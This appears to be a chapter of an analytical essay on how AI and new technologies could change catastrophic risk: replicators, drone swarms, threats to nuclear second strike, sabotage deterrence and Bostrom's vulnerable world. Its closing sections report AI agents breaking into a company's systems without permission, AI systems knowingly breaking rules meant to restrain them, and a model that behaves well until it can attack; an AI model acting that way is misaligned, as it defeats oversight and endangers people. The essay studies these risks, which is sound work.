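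Freitas's calculation makes destruction within days look very unlikely, but it is less reassuring about the final outcome. Detecting the machines' heat would not by itself stop them, and Freitas relied on defenders having effective countermeasures ready. Some bacteria can double in 20 minutes, but limited food and predators keep them from overrunning the planet. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an artificial replicator might have no natural predators, which is also one of the main worries about mirror bacteria.

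By 2004, Drexler thought the debate was focused on the wrong danger. In *Safe exponential manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. A factory could instead contain vast numbers of tiny machines fixed in place, which would depend on supplied chemicals and power and could not escape. A replicator able to survive in the wild would be hard to design and of little use to its makers, so it would be very unlikely to arise by accident. Phoenix and Drexler worried more that governments would use such factories to make huge quantities of ordinary weapons that don't copy themselves.

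That is the more plausible danger. A technology that could build complex machines for little more than the cost of their raw materials would make the two billion drones in the earlier calculation affordable. It would help less with nuclear weapons, because it rearranges atoms without changing one element into another and so could not make plutonium.

### Can anyone build it?

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought that Drexler's assemblers were impossible. In 2001, he objected that the "fingers" needed to control every atom in a reaction would be too fat to fit in the space available, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would hold whole reactive molecules and press them together. Living cells already contain molecular machines that build with precision, such as the ribosome,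 which assembles proteins by following genetic instructions.

When Drexler and Smalley debated in print in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he said these work in water, where chemistry can't make steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water, and that Smalley was attacking a design that wasn't his. Smalley had shown that one kind of assembler wouldn't work, but he hadn't ruled out every other kind. The working example Drexler had pointed to in nature was much less versatile than the machine he wanted. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and called for experiments.

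Laboratories have made progress since then, though mostly on separate pieces of the problem. Physicists have been able to move single atoms since 1989, when researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, and others have since placed individual phosphorus atoms in silicon to make experimental electronic devices. Chemists at the University of Manchester have made a molecular machine that joins amino acids in a set order, but it took hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds several a second. Biologists can fold DNA into chosen shapes and use AI to design proteins that don't exist in nature. Nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose molecular factory, or a non-biological machine that can gather raw materials and copy itself.

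MacAskill and Moorhouse say nanotechnology will probably come late in a technology explosion. They don't give a specific reason, but the most likely one is that it would require slow experiments, since each generation of molecular tools would have to help build the next.

This kind of manufacturing could arrive sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe one route to it through synthetic biology, which may depend less on slow experiments. Drexler argued in 2024 that AI had removed an important obstacle by making it much easier to design proteins that fit together. And if a century of progress took ten years, even a technology that arrived near the end of that period would come less than a decade after it began.

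### How do they compare with nuclear arms?

Drones carry little explosive energy but are strong in nearly every other respect. If 8.2 billion drones, about one for each person on Earth, each carried a gram of explosive (a figure chosen for easy arithmetic), they would release about 8 kilotons in total, roughly half the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Total yield matters little, though, for a weapon that kills one person at a time.

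Drones currently fall furthest behind nuclear weapons on cost. In the nuclear winter study by Xia and colleagues, 500 warheads of 100 kilotons would kill 164 million people directly, or about 330,000 per warhead. Even at $30 million a warhead, that is around $90 a death, compared with $10,000 for drones in Ukraine. The film's imaginary drones would be slightly cheaper than the warheads, at $50 a death.

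| | Drone swarms | Atomically precise manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released | Far less than nuclear arms | Far less per kilogram, since it is limited to chemical energy |
| Deaths per attack | Perhaps thousands now, and millions only with far more production | Possibly everyone, if runaway replicators can exist |
| Deaths per dollar | About a hundred times worse than warheads aimed at cities | Possibly better than any existing weapon, after a very expensive invention |
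| Number of possible attackers | Many for small attacks, but only industrial powers for the largest | None today, and possibly many if the factories spread |
| Likelihood of use | Very high, since armies use drones daily | Low for replicators, which would threaten their makers too, but higher for weapons from the factories |

The nanotechnology column is mostly guesswork, because nobody can estimate the cost of a machine without knowing how to design it. The drone column is based on a real war, and its last row deserves more weight than it usually gets. No state has killed anyone with a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, while drones probably killed tens of thousands of people in 2024.

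## Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence without making weapons more destructive. It could help a state destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or shoot down the ones that survive, which would reduce the fear of retaliation that discourages nuclear attacks. AI probably could not do this reliably against a large, well-hidden arsenal, but a government that wrongly believed its rival would soon be able to do it might still start a war.

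### Why losing a second strike could be worse than facing a bigger bomb

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. To keep that capability, states hide some of their missiles on submarines or on lorries that move around the countryside. An enemy that can't find them all has to expect the remaining missiles to hit its cities.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple model of the decision to attack. A first strike destroys all of the enemy's weapons with probability π. If it fails, the attacker suffers a nuclear war that costs it D. The attack also has a fixed cost, I. Attacking is worthwhile only if the attacker values victory at more than

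V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose that I is small enough to ignore. If a first strike has an even chance of success, victory must be worth more than D to justify it. At a 90 per cent chance, victory need only be worth more than a ninth of D, and at 99 per cent, more than a ninety-ninth. A bigger bomb raises D and makes a first strike less attractive, while a better way of finding or stopping the enemy's weapons raises π and makes it more attractive. A technology that removed the enemy's ability to strike back could therefore matter more than a larger bomb.

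The model assumes that the strike either succeeds completely or fails, and that the attacker knows the odds. But some weapons might survive, and a few would be enough for terrible retaliation. One American Ohio-class submarine can carry around 90 warheads. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues simulated, each warhead killed about 80,000 people directly. At that rate, 90 would kill about seven million.

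The political scientist James Fearon applies this logic to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025). Following the economist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they allowed a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

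### Who thinks AI could remove it?

A "wonder weapon" is a suddenly acquired capability that gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. The idea comes from a RAND paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, and Mitre (2025) summarised it for a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. His example was a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not launch a cyberattack in return. Such an attack would give a great military advantage, but the victim would still have its nuclear missiles.

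*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI-designed drones or cyberweapons might let a state subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. To upset the nuclear balance and gain a "strategic monopoly", a state would need something more. The possibilities the paper raises include sensors that could detect submarines throughout the oceans, a way to locate every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that could stop any retaliation.

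Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is much more confident. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he writes that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent, and that a lead of a year or two could be decisive. His main precedent is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this general view the "dominance doctrine" and points out that it assumes the winner can control its superintelligence.

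Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War shows what a technological lead can do to a conventional army. Fearon accepts that AI could provide such a lead, but he denies that it would let anyone conquer a nuclear state unless it could also neutralize that state's nuclear weapons.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its weapons at almost the same time. Missile silos are easy to find because they stay in one place, but submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so navies search mainly by sound, and modern missile submarines are very quiet. AI might find them by combining faint signals from many sensors. It might also find missile lorries by combining satellite images with intercepted communications.

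*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. Before the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class missile submarines first went to sea, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of the level now expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The example leaves out any similar progress in hiding submarines. Sensors would also still have to be deployed across the ocean.

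Fearon lists several countermeasures. A worried state could keep bombers in the air, hide spare weapons and build many decoys. If missile submarines did become easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies couldn't reach them.

He argues more generally that too many things would have to go right. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need about a 99.9 per cent chance against each. The chances may not be independent, though, since one flaw in the attacker's sensors could save every launcher and one breakthrough could expose them all.

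Nobody could rehearse such an attack under realistic conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. He also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that a defender could add enough decoys to make it impossible for any computer to combine the data from so many sensors. Geist's claim may be too strong, because proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and an attacker might need only a good approximation in one particular case.

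Fearon's argument also works better for some states than for others. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and usually has only one on patrol. An enemy that found that submarine and bombed the base where the others dock could remove Britain's second strike with two successful attacks. (It would still have to worry about Britain's allies.)

The risk also depends on how quickly each side can adapt. A state can put bombers in the air within hours, but a new class of submarine takes well over a decade to build. An attacker would face delays too if it needed new sensors and missiles. The defender would be in most danger if the attacker already had the hardware and lacked only the ability to interpret its sensor data, because AI could supply that almost overnight.

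### Stopping the missiles that survive

A missile defence would have to be almost perfect to remove a large state's second strike. If Russia launched 1,500 warheads and the defence stopped 99 per cent of them, 15 would still get through. If each killed 80,000 people, the total would be about 1.2 million deaths.

Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack in April 2024 as evidence that missile defence could improve this much. Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. But more than half of the weapons were slow drones, and none carried a nuclear warhead. Intercontinental missiles are faster and can release decoys in space, where a light balloon travels like a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it.

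Aschenbrenner also expects automated factories to make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. That would be a real change because a defender would then have enough interceptors to shoot at every decoy. But an attacker with similar factories could make more decoys and missiles.

A state could also avoid the defence altogether. Fearon mentions missiles that change course unpredictably, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo that can travel very long distances. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon partly because of American missile defence. Fearon also suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities, as gangs smuggle drugs. That comparison is less reassuring than he makes it sound, because a drug gang can survive losing a shipment, but a government's discovery of a foreign nuclear bomb in one of its cities could start a war.

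Fearon considers a disarming strike and a near-perfect defence separately, and finds both unlikely. However, an attacker could combine imperfect versions of the two. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of 1,500 warheads, 75 would survive. A defence that stopped 90 per cent of those would let through seven or eight, enough to kill around 600,000 people. Almost any leader would consider that a catastrophe, but a leader who expected to lose everything by waiting might accept it.

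### Attacking the chain of command

An attacker could also try to stop missiles from being launched instead of destroying them. Aschenbrenner mentions the possibility of remotely deactivating every nuclear weapon. AI would have to break into some of the world's best-protected computer systems, remain undetected, and disable enough of them at the right moment. The victim could eventually repair the damage, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the repairs were finished.

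The standard protection against hacking is an "air gap", which keeps critical computers disconnected from outside networks. Air gaps can fail, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet. States can also rely less on computers. Fearon suggests printed tables of random codes known only to the sender and receiver. Every British prime minister writes letters by hand telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could manipulate or blackmail the people in charge.

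He also suggests that fear of hacking might make governments slower to start wars. If every army suspects that hackers have got into its systems, none can be confident that a complex operation will work.

But some defences against a surprise attack make an accidental war more likely. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how faster and stealthier weapons leave less time to decide, which has led some American strategists to propose an AI system that could retaliate automatically. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a false alarm, but an automatic system might have treated it as real.

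### Could cyberattacks alone kill as many people as nuclear weapons?

A cyberattack can also kill people directly, by disabling the power, water and hospitals they depend on. AI is making large attacks easier to carry out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites reports by OpenAI, METR and the British government's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to restrain them. A state that released an AI cyberweapon might therefore be unable to control how far the attack went.

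No cyberattack has come close to killing as many people as a nuclear attack could. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand.

Hurricane Maria is a better guide to a long blackout. It knocked out almost all of Puerto Rico's electricity in 2017, in some places for most of a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the disaster caused 2,975 deaths in about five months, or about one for every 1,100 inhabitants. At the same rate, a disaster covering the whole United States would kill around 300,000 people. Peter Pry, who had worked for a congressional commission on electromagnetic attacks, gave a far higher estimate. He told Congress in 2015 that a year-long national blackout could kill up to nine in ten Americans, or about 300 million.

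These estimates differ a thousandfold, mainly because they imply different things about recovery. Puerto Rico received food, fuel and repair crews from outside, which a whole continent might not. Pry's figure requires a modern country to go a year without restoring enough power to feed its people. A cyberattack would leave most power stations and transformers intact, so this seems unlikely unless the attackers could keep disrupting repairs for months. Hundreds of thousands of deaths are a credible worst case for a cyberattack on one large country, while a hundred million would require a much more complete collapse.

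A cyberattack could more easily reach that total by causing a nuclear war. A government whose communications suddenly failed might conclude that missiles would come next.

### How could an unfounded fear start a war?

In a crisis, a state that thinks its rival can destroy its weapons has a reason to use them before it loses them. The rival knows this, so it has a reason to strike even sooner. Both states can have these reasons even if neither wants a war and the technology they fear doesn't work.

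Rendall and colleagues accept that Fearon may be right about countermeasures, but argue that fear of a disarming strike could still make states quick to fire. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that, in practice, states would move closer to hair-trigger alert and have to take more ambiguous warnings seriously.

Fearon largely agrees about this danger. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, because few political aims would justify the risk, and worries more about two frightened states in an intense crisis. He proposes making second-strike forces more secure. That should help if the other side can see that it has worked, but a state finds hidden weapons reassuring partly because nobody else can count them.

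AI could also lead to war before it produces any new weapon. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming too strong later, whereas a state launches a pre-emptive attack when it thinks its enemy is about to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In both cases, the potential attacker chose to accept a new nuclear rival.

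Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect similar restraint over AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop a rival's research, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. They think preventive war would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

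In another chapter of the RAND volume, Karl Mueller notes that China might prefer to let the United States develop the technology first and then copy it. A government with that plan would have good reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to attack them.

### Could states deter one another by threatening sabotage?

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to prevent any state from getting far enough ahead to disarm the others. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under this arrangement, no state would try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

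The sabotage would begin with spying and secret interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, if necessary, missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists by default, because AI projects are much easier to damage than to protect. Building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

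To keep the threat of attacks on AI data centres from causing a wider war, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states agree in advance on what each level of escalation means, and build the centres far from cities. It also recommends inspections, so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs ordinary AI services.

Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence in several ways. A nuclear attack is obvious, and the victim can strike back afterwards. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, and Ord's work on intelligence explosions suggests that nobody could be certain from a limited set of measurements that one was under way. A state might therefore start a war over an ordinary research project by acting too early, or lose its chance by waiting too long. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability depends on each side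 being able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it.

Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favour cyberattacks partly because the victim may mistake a sabotaged training run for bad luck. But a victim that makes this mistake won't learn that trying again is dangerous, and one that discovers the sabotage may retaliate. A project whose security is weak enough for rival governments to sabotage it may also be weak enough for criminals to steal from it, which would undermine Hendrycks and colleagues' separate plan to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

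The most serious problem with MAIM is that if cyberattacks fail, the remaining threat is to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. That threat is hard to believe, and carrying it out could cause the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first state with advanced AI would dominate all others completely, so a state that waited could not count on retaliating later. Rivals might risk bombing if that were true, but they would have much less reason to if Fearon is right that nuclear states would remain safe from conquest.

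Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections in return for being left alone. This use of the threat is more modest and more plausible, because it only requires rivals to prefer inspections to constant interference.

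## What changes if many people can use such weapons?

Nuclear deterrence works partly because only nine states have the weapons, and each has territory and a population that an enemy could threaten in return. Deterrence would work much less well if thousands or millions of people could kill on a similar scale, since some of them would not care about punishment and others would expect to escape it. A weapon available to that many people could be more dangerous than nuclear arms even if each attack killed far fewer people. The size of the added danger depends on how many people would use the weapon, and there is little evidence on that.

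### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

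Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery instead of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have guessed correctly.

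In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, once bombs began destroying cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until too little industry is left to make another bomb.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent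 of humanity, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which this could happen.

| Vulnerability | Who causes the disaster | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups, because mass destruction has become easy | Easy nukes |
| Type 2a | A few powerful states, because they gain by attacking | Nuclear forces that can't survive a first strike |
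| Type 2b | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight harm for their own benefit | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
| Type 0 | Well-meaning people who misjudge a risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Honest miscalculation is more plausible than the last example suggests. Scientists predicted that an American hydrogen bomb tested in March 1954 would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

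When many people can attack, a weapon's danger depends on both how easy it is to make and how much harm it does. Suppose five semi-skilled people could make a weapon in a year. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a bomb of a few kilotons, but that civilisation would probably last only a few years if it were a disease that could kill billions after a single release.

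Nick Bostrom does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* (2021), he and Matthew van der Merwe again called it an open question, but argued that nobody should be confident it is false.

### Bill Joy's earlier version

The computer scientist Bill Joy had made a similar argument two decades before in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), which warned of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought that people would need only knowledge, not rare materials or large facilities, to make weapons based on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Unlike bombs, these weapons could also copy themselves. And since companies were developing the underlying technologies for profit, governments could not confine this work to secret laboratories.

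Joy rejected building shields against such weapons because he expected the shields to be at least as dangerous. For example, Drexler proposed an artificial immune system to protect the biosphere from replicators, but Joy thought the system might attack the biosphere itself. He favored giving up dangerous research instead, and cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. Bostrom agrees about a few especially dangerous lines of research, but thinks stopping technology in general is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe.

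Joy also thought molecular assemblers would quite likely become possible within 20 years, but they did not. His argument is weakest in claiming that knowledge alone is enough, as the novices' failures in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggest. The claim fits software much better, because a person who knows how to write a cyberweapon needs little else.

### A million people at one in a million

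A simple formula shows why the number of possible attackers matters so much. Suppose that N actors could use a weapon, and that each has a probability p of attacking successfully in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them attacks is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten governments each have a one in a thousand chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 1 per cent. If a million people each have a one in a million chance, it is about 63 per cent, because there are 100,000 times as many people as governments and each is only a thousand times less likely to attack. Over ten years, the chance of an attack is just under 10 per cent with the ten governments, while the chance of avoiding one with the million people is about 1 in 22,000. Keeping the yearly risk from the million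 people to 1 per cent would require each person's chance of attacking to be no more than about one in a hundred million.

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on N times p, the expected number of attacks a year. The chance of at least one attack matters most for a disease that could kill billions, while the number of attacks matters more for a weapon that destroys one city.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", his term for people whom no punishment would deter from mass destruction. One in a million of today's population is 8,200 people. If each of them destroyed a city and killed 140,000 people, the higher estimate for Hiroshima, about 1.15 billion would die, just short of his threshold for devastation. A weapon no stronger than the Hiroshima bomb could therefore come close to devastating civilisation if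 everyone could make one. If only 30,000 specialists could make it, the chance that any of them belonged to the residual would be about 3 per cent at the same rate.

The formula assumes that people decide independently, which they may not. Suppose that safeguards prevent all attacks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth year each of a million people has a ten-in-a-million chance of attacking. Each person's average yearly chance is still one in a million, but the yearly chance of any attack falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. The expected number of attacks stays the same, because about ten occur in the bad year. Imitation could have a similar effect, since one spectacular attack would give other people the idea.

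The formula also assumes that p stays constant. If one person in a million would attack at the first opportunity and nobody else ever would, a group of a million has a 63 per cent chance of containing an attacker, and waiting ten years doesn't change that. The risk would grow only as new people joined the group or existing members changed. The first people to acquire a weapon may also be those who most want to use it, in which case the next million users would add less danger than the formula implies.

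The value of p already accounts for existing defences, and better ones would lower it. In the example with a million people, stopping nine out of ten attacks would reduce the yearly risk from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent would require stopping 99 out of 100.

### Can defences catch up?

How well defenders could do that depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that growing investment on both sides tends to help the attacker first and the defender later. One of their examples is the Maginot Line. France did not extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap and done better, even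 against a bigger German army.

Their model of cyberattacks works in the same way. A program contains V flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them separately. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has not found and fixed. If the attacker finds A flaws at random and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have

A × (V − D) / V

usable flaws. Suppose that there are ten flaws and both sides make the same effort. If each finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds nine, this drops back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. The attacker does best when each side has found half of the flaws.

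Extending the example to many attackers shows that they greatly weaken an incomplete defence but not a complete one. If the defender has fixed five of the ten flaws, one attacker who finds a single flaw has an even chance that it is usable. Fifty such attackers, searching separately, would almost certainly find all five remaining flaws between them. If the defender has fixed all ten, the fifty attackers find nothing they can use.

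In the model, no new flaws appear, but real defences are rarely complete because software companies add new code all the time and many users are slow to install fixes. But if both sides used similar AI tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this would help the defender. They think the same pattern may apply to defence against drone swarms but probably not to missile defence.

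It is less clear whether this applies to disease, because defenders can't list every possible germ and prepare for each one. They would have to rely on protection that works against nearly all of them, such as cleaner indoor air. Even if defenders eventually gain the advantage, a technology explosion could bring the dangerous early period before anyone has built much protection.

### How many people would try?

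The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. In a blog post that shares its title with Bostrom's paper, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has never seen data supporting the common claim that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He also worries that reasoning from extreme and unlikely cases produces bad policy.

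The history of terrorism gives him some support. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and no terrorist attack in the 25 years since has killed as many. The Los Alamos researchers Generous, Cook and Pruet are more worried about the future, but they write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that AI does not yet seem to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society. They warn that this may reflect only the current state of the technology.

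The lack of a trend is only weak evidence against a discovery as sudden as the atomic bomb, but the record also gives no reason to expect a black ball.

Mass killings may also be rare because very few people want to kill on a huge scale. Cars, guns and poisons are easy to get, but hardly anyone uses them to kill as many strangers as possible. Most terrorists want to change a government's policy or win supporters, and killing everyone would achieve neither. Bostrom lists a wider range of possible motives, including revenge, delusion, extortion and curiosity. He compares such attackers to hackers who have shut down city services for ransom, but accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon.

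Airline pilots provide a rough check, because each could kill a hundred or more people on almost any working day. In about half a dozen airliner crashes since the early 1990s, investigators have concluded or suspected that a pilot crashed the plane on purpose. If the world had roughly 200,000 airline pilots on average over those three decades, that is about one such crash a year for every million pilots.

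This matches the figure in the earlier example, but most of these pilots seem to have wanted to die rather than to kill as many people as possible, and someone willing to destroy one aircraft might be unwilling to kill a billion people. Pilots also go through screening that the general public does not. One in a million may be much too high for a weapon that kills billions, but the pilot cases show that it is not absurd.

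A better reason for reassurance is that large plots tend to fail. Members quarrel, make mistakes, talk to their families or go to the police. These risks add up as a group grows, just as the small risk from each person adds up across a million possible attackers. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plot in a year, a group of five has a 77 per cent chance of keeping its secret that long, and a group of fifty has only an 8 per cent chance.

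AI could weaken this protection by replacing the people whom a plotter now has to recruit. Aum Shinrikyo needed chemists and biologists willing to join a murderous cult. Someone with a capable AI system and an automated laboratory might need no accomplices. The AI could still refuse to help, or its maker could notice what the user was doing, but not if the user had a private copy without safeguards. Generous and colleagues say they have found no satisfactory answer to the problem of wide access. Safeguards on models are easy to break, freely available models are not far behind the best commercial ones, and no country can control what others release.

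### Would it help to watch everybody?

Bostrom concludes that only two changes would protect the world against black balls in general. States would need "preventive policing" good enough to stop almost any individual or small group before it acted, and the world would need some authority able to make states cooperate when their security was at stake. Such global governance would address the danger from states and deal with any country that refused to police its own people.

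He finds the alternatives too weak. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction, for example, might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future disaster would take. If one, ten, a hundred and a thousand are about equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers helps only if it leaves fewer than the number required.

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very effective policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. At his illustrative price of $140 a person, monitoring today's population would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or roughly 1 per cent of world output.

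False suspicion would probably be a bigger problem than money. If 8,200 people out of 8.2 billion were potential mass murderers, a system that wrongly suspected one innocent person in a thousand would produce 8.2 million false suspects, a thousand for every real one. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for each genuine plotter. To meet even that ratio, the system could wrongly suspect no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

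The greatest danger of the Panopticon is the government that runs it. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help dictators crush rebellions and let an intolerant majority persecute everyone else, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power. Twentieth-century governments killed tens of millions of their own people without anything like these tools, far more than terrorists have ever killed, so the Panopticon would increase a well-documented danger to reduce a hypothetical one.

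Bostrom replies that engineers could design the system so that several independent bodies had to agree before anyone saw the recordings, and that starting carefully in calm times might prevent a much worse project begun in panic. He also argues that waiting for clear evidence may not work, because such a system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond.

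The point about timing is good, but it supports preparation in general more than it supports the Panopticon. Bostrom leaves the overall balance open and says it might be prudent to start with narrower measures, such as background checks for people in certain laboratories. These reduce the number of people who can attack and restrict everyone else's freedom much less.

### States, small groups and AI systems

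States are few and have a great deal to lose, so the main worry is their incentives rather than their number. The chance that they cause a disaster in any given year may still not be tiny. Bostrom cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war, which works out to a risk of at least 1.5 per cent a year over 45 years. Other scholars think the risk was always very low.

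States are also less unified than the formula assumes. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch. And if a weapon spread widely, a government could use it secretly and let suspicion fall on thousands of others. Generous and colleagues list losing the ability to identify an attacker with confidence among the ways deterrence could fail.

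The formula fits small groups best because they are numerous and mostly independent, and some of them don't fear death. Their lack of materials, skill and reliable members protects the world from them today. AI is most likely to supply the skill and reduce the need for members, so the danger from small groups would grow fastest for weapons that need few rare materials, such as cyberweapons and perhaps engineered diseases.

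AI systems acting against human wishes would be a new kind of attacker. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without permission, though they targeted data rather than human life. Generous and colleagues point out that a powerful AI outside human control might be impossible to deter, because its motives would differ from people's and it would have nothing that people could easily threaten.

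The formula fails badly for such systems, because copies of one model are not independent. If there were a 1 per cent chance that a widely used model would attack people when it could, the risk would stay near 1 per cent even with a million copies, because either all of them would be dangerous or none would. But in the bad case, a million attackers might act together, with none likely to report the others to the police.

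An AI system would also be free of the main restraint on using biological weapons, the risk of infecting oneself, because a computer can't catch a disease. It would still need people to run the power stations and factories it depends on until robots could do that work. A system with long-term goals might therefore wait until then to attack, so its earlier good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards.

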